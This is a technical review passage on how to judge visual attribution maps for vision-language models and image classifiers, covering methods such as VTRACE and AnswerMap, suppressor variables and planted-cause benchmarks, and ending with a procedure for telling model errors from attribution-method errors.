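Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, give the example of an officer's cap. Among 176 image patches, the cap ranked only 164th when they counted its direct influence on the answer. Following the single strongest path through the model's intermediate words raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. Their method, VTRACE, stores the direct influence of each token on each later one in a matrix $W$ and sums over paths of every length:

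$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much longer paths count. Take $\gamma = 1$ and a cap whose direct influence on the answer is 0.01. It influences "wearing" by 0.5 and "badge" by 0.3, and these words influence the answer by 0.4 and 0.5. The total is $0.01 + 0.5 \cdot 0.4 + 0.3 \cdot 0.5 = 0.36$, nearly all of it indirect.

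Across six visual reasoning benchmarks, VTRACE's rankings predicted the effect of removing and restoring tokens better than those of seven other methods. These tests don't check whether the highlighted patches show the right object. Summing over all paths could also add distractors to the map. If a model writes that the cylinder is rubber before it discusses the sphere, the cylinder can gain influence through those words. Because no entry in $W$ is negative, VTRACE can't show that the model ruled out an object.

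### Asking about rows and columns

*AnswerMap* asks the model about parts of the image separately. It cuts the image into $K$ rows and $K$ columns, shows the model one strip at a time, and asks whether the described object is in it. If $r_i$ is the probability of "yes" for row $i$ and $c_j$ the probability for column $j$, the score of the cell where they cross is

$$M_{ij} = r_i\, c_j$$

An 8-by-8 map takes 16 questions. Another version multiplies a 3-by-3 map by a 5-by-5 map, which also takes 16.

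The method has two tests. The agreement test uses descriptions from RefCOCOg, whose photographs contain several objects of the target's category. The model points at the described object, and the score (AUC) is the probability that the map ranks the cell with that point above a random cell. Chance is 0.5. The deletion test uses GQA questions that the model answered correctly. It covers the eight highest cells of an 8-by-8 map in grey and counts how many answers change. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the results were:

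| Map | Agreement with the model's pointing (AUC) | GQA answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.85 | 22.4 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 8.8 |
| Relevancy propagation | 0.66 | 17.1 |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 18.2 |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 3.0 |
| Random | 0.49 | 4.5 |

AnswerMap's agreement score comes from the combined grids, and its deletion result comes from the 8-by-8 map, which scored 0.82 on agreement. Relevancy propagation passes gradient-weighted attention back through the layers. TAM explains a word that the model generates, so its task is slightly different.

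Attention does worse than a random map on both tests. *AnswerMap* attributes this to attention sinks, because the centre of the attention map hardly moved from one description to the next. But the result depends on the model. Best-layer attention scored 0.63 on Qwen3-VL-8B.

The agreement test compares each map with the model's own pointing rather than with a true mask. For this model, the difference is small, because 94.5% of its points fell inside the correct box. A bigger problem is that the score barely tests whether a map singles out the right object. In a photograph of three giraffes, each covering 4 of 64 cells, a map that marks only the right one would get an AUC of 0.97. A map that marks all three equally would still get 0.91, which is higher than AnswerMap's average.

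AnswerMap did less well when its maps were compared with the true boxes. The weighted centre of its map fell inside the correct box for 67.5% of the descriptions, compared with 40.5% for the centre of the image. This measure can penalise a map that marks two objects, because the weighted centre can lie between them.

Deleting the marked region tests whether it affects the answer, but more than three quarters of the correct answers did not change. Models can answer some questions without the image, but even when *AnswerMap* kept only questions that needed the image and had answers other than yes or no, deleting the region changed only 30% of the answers. The eight marked cells may miss part of the object, or the model may infer the answer from the surroundings.

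Multiplying rows by columns also creates false marks when two matching objects lie on a diagonal. Suppose one truck is in the top-left cell of a 4-by-4 grid and another is in the bottom-right cell. The model says "yes" with probability 0.9 for the strips that contain a truck and 0.1 for the others:

| | Column 1 (0.9) | Column 2 (0.1) | Column 3 (0.1) | Column 4 (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0.9) | **0.81** | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
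| Row 2 (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Row 3 (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Row 4 (0.9) | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | **0.81** |

The trucks are in the bold cells, but the two empty corners score just as highly. The trucks hold only about 40% of the total, and the weighted centre falls in the middle of the picture, where there is nothing. Combining grids can't fix this, because a product of such maps is still a row profile multiplied by a column profile. For any map of this form,

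$$M_{11}\, M_{44} = M_{14}\, M_{41}$$

so if both trucks score 0.81, at least one of the empty corners must score 0.81 or more.

The false corners disappear if the model can tell the trucks apart within a strip. In an example with GPT-6-sol, the description was "a truck number 14 on a snow bank", and two trucks stood side by side. The 8-by-8 map marked both trucks. Combining several grids narrowed the map to the right one, but took 58 questions. This worked because the description mentions things visible in a strip. "The truck on the left" would be much harder, since the model isn't told where in the photograph a strip comes from.

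### Focused attention and correct answers

People often trust an answer more when the attention map is concentrated in one place, but Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, found no significant correlation between concentration and correctness. Across 3,090 questions with LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, the correlation with a correct answer was −0.012 for how spread out the attention was and 0.001 for how many separate clusters it formed. Still, masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 on PaliGemma.

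Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, report the same correlations and drops in accuracy. The two papers use the same set of questions and share most of their authors, so this isn't independent confirmation.

The near-zero correlations concern the shape of the attention map, not its position. A map concentrated on the purple cylinder has the same spread and number of clusters as one concentrated on the cyan sphere. Models could still answer correctly more often when they attend to the right object. Attention also contains more information than these two measures capture. A classifier trained on attention features from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.73, although one trained on the model's hidden vectors reached 0.96.

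*AnswerMap* found that deleting the most attended cells changed fewer answers than deleting random ones. This may differ from the masking result because *AnswerMap* deleted only 12.5% of the image, while Mann and colleagues masked 30% of the patches. If many of the most attended patches are sinks, a small deletion may remove little else, while a larger one also removes patches that affect the answer.

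There is some evidence that where a model attends affects how well it finds objects. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, found that answer tokens attend only weakly to the relevant visual tokens in the final layers. They added a training objective that moves attention onto the target, and the models became better at pointing to objects and at finding the object a phrase describes. The retrained models' attention maps also look much more selective, but this is partly because the new objective trained the models to attend to the target.

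## Does a map on the wrong object mean the explanation is wrong?

The earlier objection about the car and the road applies to every test that scores a map against a mask. If the model used a distractor, a shadow or the background, an accurate map gets a low score.

This is especially likely for objects that usually appear together. Besides the map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet, Zhang and colleagues report the same problem with skis and ski poles. They count both as failures, in which attention "falsely focuses" on the wrong thing. But in the same paper, the map for "father" falls mostly on a child, and they take this as a sign of what the classifier has learned about fathers. The maps alone don't justify treating these cases differently, because each one marks something that often accompanies the named object. Removing the faucet and measuring the logit for "sink" would directly test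 whether the classifier relies on the faucet.

The scenery can also mislead a model. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that label a green, hilly landscape a "herd of sheep" when it contains no sheep. An accurate map for the sheep label would have to mark the hills.

### What a plain background rules out

CLEVR-XAI images have a plain grey floor, so they contain no scenery of this kind. Their objects also often stand close together or overlap, which makes it harder for a network to recognise a shape from the empty space around it. The network could still use shadows and other objects as evidence.

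The check with colour questions, described earlier, tests whether the network relied on shadows. If it had often done so, accurate maps should have scored higher on colour questions than on the whole set, but the best methods' scores hardly changed.

This result is reassuring only if the maps would have shown the network using shadows. A method that outlined the object named in the question would score the same on both sets, whatever the network did. The check is circular because it uses the maps to validate the masks, which are themselves meant to validate the maps.

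The network's accuracy provides evidence that doesn't depend on the maps. Suppose the network reads the colour from a random distractor in a share $s$ of the colour questions and answers all the others correctly. With eight colours, the distractor gives the right answer one time in eight, so

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-s) + \frac{s}{8} = 1 - \frac{7s}{8}$$

The Relation Network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. If it did equally well on the colour questions, $s$ can be at most about 2%, so it can't have read colours from the wrong object very often. Other objects may still have influenced its logits less directly.

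### Inputs that help without being related to the answer

An input can improve a model's answers even if it is unrelated to the correct answer. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain the idea with two inputs:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Here $z$ is the correct answer, either 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is noise. The second input contains only noise, so it can't predict $z$. But a model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly, because the noise cancels.

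Something similar could happen in a CLEVR scene, where the lighting varies slightly. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of the sphere, which depends on its material and the lighting, and $x_2$ the brightness of the floor, which depends only on the lighting. The floor says nothing about the material, but subtracting its brightness corrects for the light. With $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, the output is $4 - 3 = 1$, and the two inputs get these scores:

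| | Sphere ($x_1 = 4$) | Floor ($x_2 = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −3 |
| Output after setting this input to zero | −3 | 4 |
| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

The sign of the score doesn't identify the suppressor. If $\eta$ is −3 instead, the inputs are −2 and −3, and the output is still 1. Gradient times input now gives the sphere −2 and the floor +3, so a map that keeps only positive scores would mark only the floor.

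Wilming and colleagues also derive the best possible classifier for a version with random noise in both inputs. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights are

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Whenever the noise is correlated, the gradient gives the suppressor a score other than zero. So do two tests that measure how much the error grows when one removes an input or shuffles its values between examples. The covariance, which they call the pattern, gives the suppressor zero. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods perform poorly when the data contain suppressors.

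Whether a map that marks the floor is wrong depends on what the map is for. Wilming and colleagues require an important input to be statistically related to the correct answer, so by their definition a map shouldn't mark the floor. But the model used the floor, so a map of what affected its output should include it. The covariance instead describes which inputs vary with the answer in the data. The gradient is more relevant for finding out which object a model used, and a mask that covers only the sphere is too narrow for that purpose.

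A high score on a distractor doesn't mean the model took its answer from that object. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes this point about protected attributes, such as a person's sex. A model may give such an attribute weight only to remove its influence from other inputs. Similarly, a network could use the purple cylinder to estimate the lighting while getting the material from the sphere.

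A score of zero also doesn't prove that the model ignored an object. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows this for a class of methods, including integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. For $f(x) = 4x(1-x)$ with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives $x = 1$ a score of $f(1) - f(0) = 0$, yet halving $x$ would raise the output from 0 to 1.

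### Training a model to use a known object

Researchers can avoid guessing what a model uses by controlling what it learns. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects from 10 classes into scenes from 10 classes, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both with parts of the images missing. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

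| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into a scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1 | 9.8 |
| Scene without the object | 9.7 | 95.5 |

Guessing would give 10%. In a picture of a dog in a bamboo forest, the map should therefore give the dog much more attribution for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. Among the pixel maps, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference, while guided backpropagation tended to give similar maps for both classifiers.

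In a finer test, Yang and Kim varied how many scene classes contained dogs during training. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when only that class had contained dogs, but only from 95% to 93% when all ten classes had. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's importance, while the other pixel maps changed much less.

Grad-CAM succeeds here but came last on CLEVR-XAI. The pasted objects are a third to a half the size of the scene, which suits a coarse map like Grad-CAM's. The two classifiers also learned different features, so this test doesn't require the method to pick out one of several objects within the same network.

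Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it hardly changed any of the network's logits. Every method tested except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave that area much more attribution with the dog than without it in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim count this as a false explanation, but the dog may still affect the network, since some of its pixels could raise a logit while others lower it by the same amount. They kept only positive scores, so an accurate map of those opposing effects could fail the test.

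Pasting an object into one class also gives a network a shortcut without forcing the network to take it. A network could still recognise the bamboo forest from the bamboo. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, close this loophole by making the original content useless:

1. They take photographs of two similar bird species and assign the labels at random, so the birds no longer predict the label.
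2. They alter part of every photograph with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area.
3. They train a network on the altered photographs. On new photographs, it can do reliably better than 50% only by detecting the alteration.
4. They measure the share of the map's total absolute score that falls in the area where the alteration can appear.

They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them reached a test accuracy above 95%. For those networks, nearly all of the map should lie in the altered area. SHAP, the best of five methods, placed 69% of its attribution there on average, while the area covered 40% of the image. Taken at face value, these averages imply that a pixel inside the area got about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside. The map therefore contained information about the cause, but nearly a third of the attribution fell outside the altered area.

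The correct area must include places where the alteration is missing, because a network can use its absence as evidence for the other label. The methods often did better when a watermark was present than when it was absent. The same difficulty arises when the answer to "Is there a cyan sphere?" is "no".

Most of the planted causes are changes to part of a photograph, such as a shift in hue, so Zhou and colleagues don't test whether a map picks out the right one of two similar objects. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic settings for even more control, and acknowledges that they may look primitive compared with real data and networks. In all these tests, researchers know the cause because they designed the task, but a method that works there may still fail on the model someone wants to explain.

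### Keeping only regions that change the answer

Another approach leaves the model as it is and tests each mask before using it. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, do this for X-rays on which experts have drawn boxes around medical findings. They ask whether the image shows evidence of a finding and keep a question only if it passes three checks:

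1. The model answers correctly.
2. The answer changes when an image-editing model removes the finding from the box.
3. The answer stays the same when the editing model changes the area outside the box.

The resulting benchmark, MedGround-Bench, has 3,940 samples from six vision-language models, divided between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. Few questions pass the checks, and for direct answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B only 2.3% did. A benchmark that assumed the model used the expert's box whenever it answered correctly would include many questions where this test found no dependence on the box.

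The table gives the average intersection over union with the expert's boxes for direct answers, in per cent, on three collections of X-rays:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Asking the model, then outlining | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5 | 7.4 | 18.3 |
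| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Single attention head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Asking the model | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| LRP | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

The ranking of methods changes between datasets. Occlusion ranks sixth on ImaGenome and second on VinDr-CXR. Gradient-weighted attention ranks second on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but its boxes contain nearly all of the expert's region and a large area outside it. A box around the whole X-ray would also contain the entire region, and the comparison doesn't include that baseline.

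The threshold that turns a map into boxes also affects the score. When Xiong and colleagues tuned it on separate questions, the average score rose from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion, which put integrated gradients ahead. MedFocus, which needs no threshold, scored 37.9%.

MedFocus is the paper's own method, and the benchmark suits it. MedFocus blacks out one anatomical region at a time, or a preset group of regions, and marks whichever lowers the probability of the answer most. The benchmark uses a similar test to select questions, keeping only those whose answer changes when the expert's region is changed. MedFocus also takes its list of 11 regions from ImaGenome, the collection on which it has its largest lead. On VinDr-CXR, it beats occlusion by only 1.3 points.

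The checks are much stronger evidence than a box alone, but they don't show that the model used everything in the box or that it used nothing outside it. An edit to the background could change the logit a lot without changing "yes" to "no". The questions that pass the checks are also unusually clear cases, so the scores may not apply to the rest.

### Can a map show that a model is sound?

A map can be accurate on the wrong object and misleading on the right one. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) train models to concentrate their attributed evidence inside human-drawn regions. They treat those regions as incomplete guidance and state that overlap with them does not establish that a model causally relies on them. This is a caveat, not an experimental finding, but it fits the brain-scan study, in which maps moved onto the tumour without a clear gain in faithfulness.

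A model can also attend to the right place and still get the content wrong. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask vision-language models to describe differences between two nearly identical pictures. In one case, the attention map covers the changed region but the text gives the wrong attribute. Comparing the map with a mask can't reveal this kind of error, because a mask specifies only a location.

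Comparisons between models have a further problem, because the attribution method can decide which model looks best. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compare six concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as parts of an object, and then use them to predict the class. They compute a map for each concept and measure the share of positive attribution inside its mask. The table gives the rank correlation between the orders in which two methods place the six models:

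| Methods compared | CUB (birds) | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM and gradient times input | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.37 |
| Guided Grad-CAM and gradient times input | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.26 |

On Pascal-Part, the model MCBM comes last with Grad-CAM (0.056) and first with gradient times input (0.059). The two methods that agree most are Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, which includes Grad-CAM's map. Correlations from only six models are imprecise, and many of the differences between scores are tiny. We can't reliably say from these results which model locates its concepts best. But with all three methods, the models score lower on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part than on CUB.

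### How to tell a model error from a method error

Suppose a model correctly answers "metal" to the question about the cyan sphere, but the map marks the purple cylinder, which is also metal. The studies above suggest a way to find out why:

1. **Check what the map explains.** Compute it for the logit of the answer the model gave, and look at the signed scores before pooling or cutting off negative values. A map for another output, or one that hides evidence against the answer, can look wrong for reasons unrelated to the model.

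2. **Change one object at a time.** Make the cylinder rubber and leave the sphere alone, then do the reverse. Measure the logit for "metal" each time, because it can change a lot before the answer does. Changing the material is better than deleting the object, since it leaves a normal scene and makes the two objects support different answers.

3. **Make control edits.** Change an unrelated area of similar size to see how much the logit moves whenever someone alters the picture. In a photograph, try more than one kind of edit. MedFocus, for example, scored 37.9% when it blacked out regions and 32.3% when an editing model repainted them.

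4. **Compare the effects.** Count an effect only if it is clearly larger than that of the control edits:

| Changing the cylinder affects the logit | Changing the sphere affects the logit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model used the cylinder, and the map is right |
| No | Yes | The model used the sphere, and the map is wrong |
| Yes | Yes | The model used both, and the map is incomplete |
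| No | No | Either object may be enough, or the model used neither |

In the last case, the next test is to change both objects together. If the logit now falls, either object alone was enough. If it doesn't, the answer probably came from somewhere else, such as the wording of the question.

5. **Find out how the distractor matters.** If changing the cylinder affects the logit, repeat the edit in many scenes. A model that reads the material from the cylinder will tend to answer "rubber" when the cylinder becomes rubber. If the logit shifts but the answer keeps following the sphere, the cylinder may be a suppressor or provide context.

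6. **Test the method on a model whose evidence is known.** Zhou and colleagues recommend such a "dry run" before anyone interprets the real model. For this case, one could train a similar network on scenes where only the sphere's material predicts the label, and confirm with edits that the network ignores the cylinder. Cutting the connections between photographs in a grid serves the same purpose. If the method still marks the cylinder with the same settings, its maps of the real model can't be trusted to tell the two objects apart. If it marks the sphere, the edits to the real model remain the better evidence, because the method may behave differently on another network.
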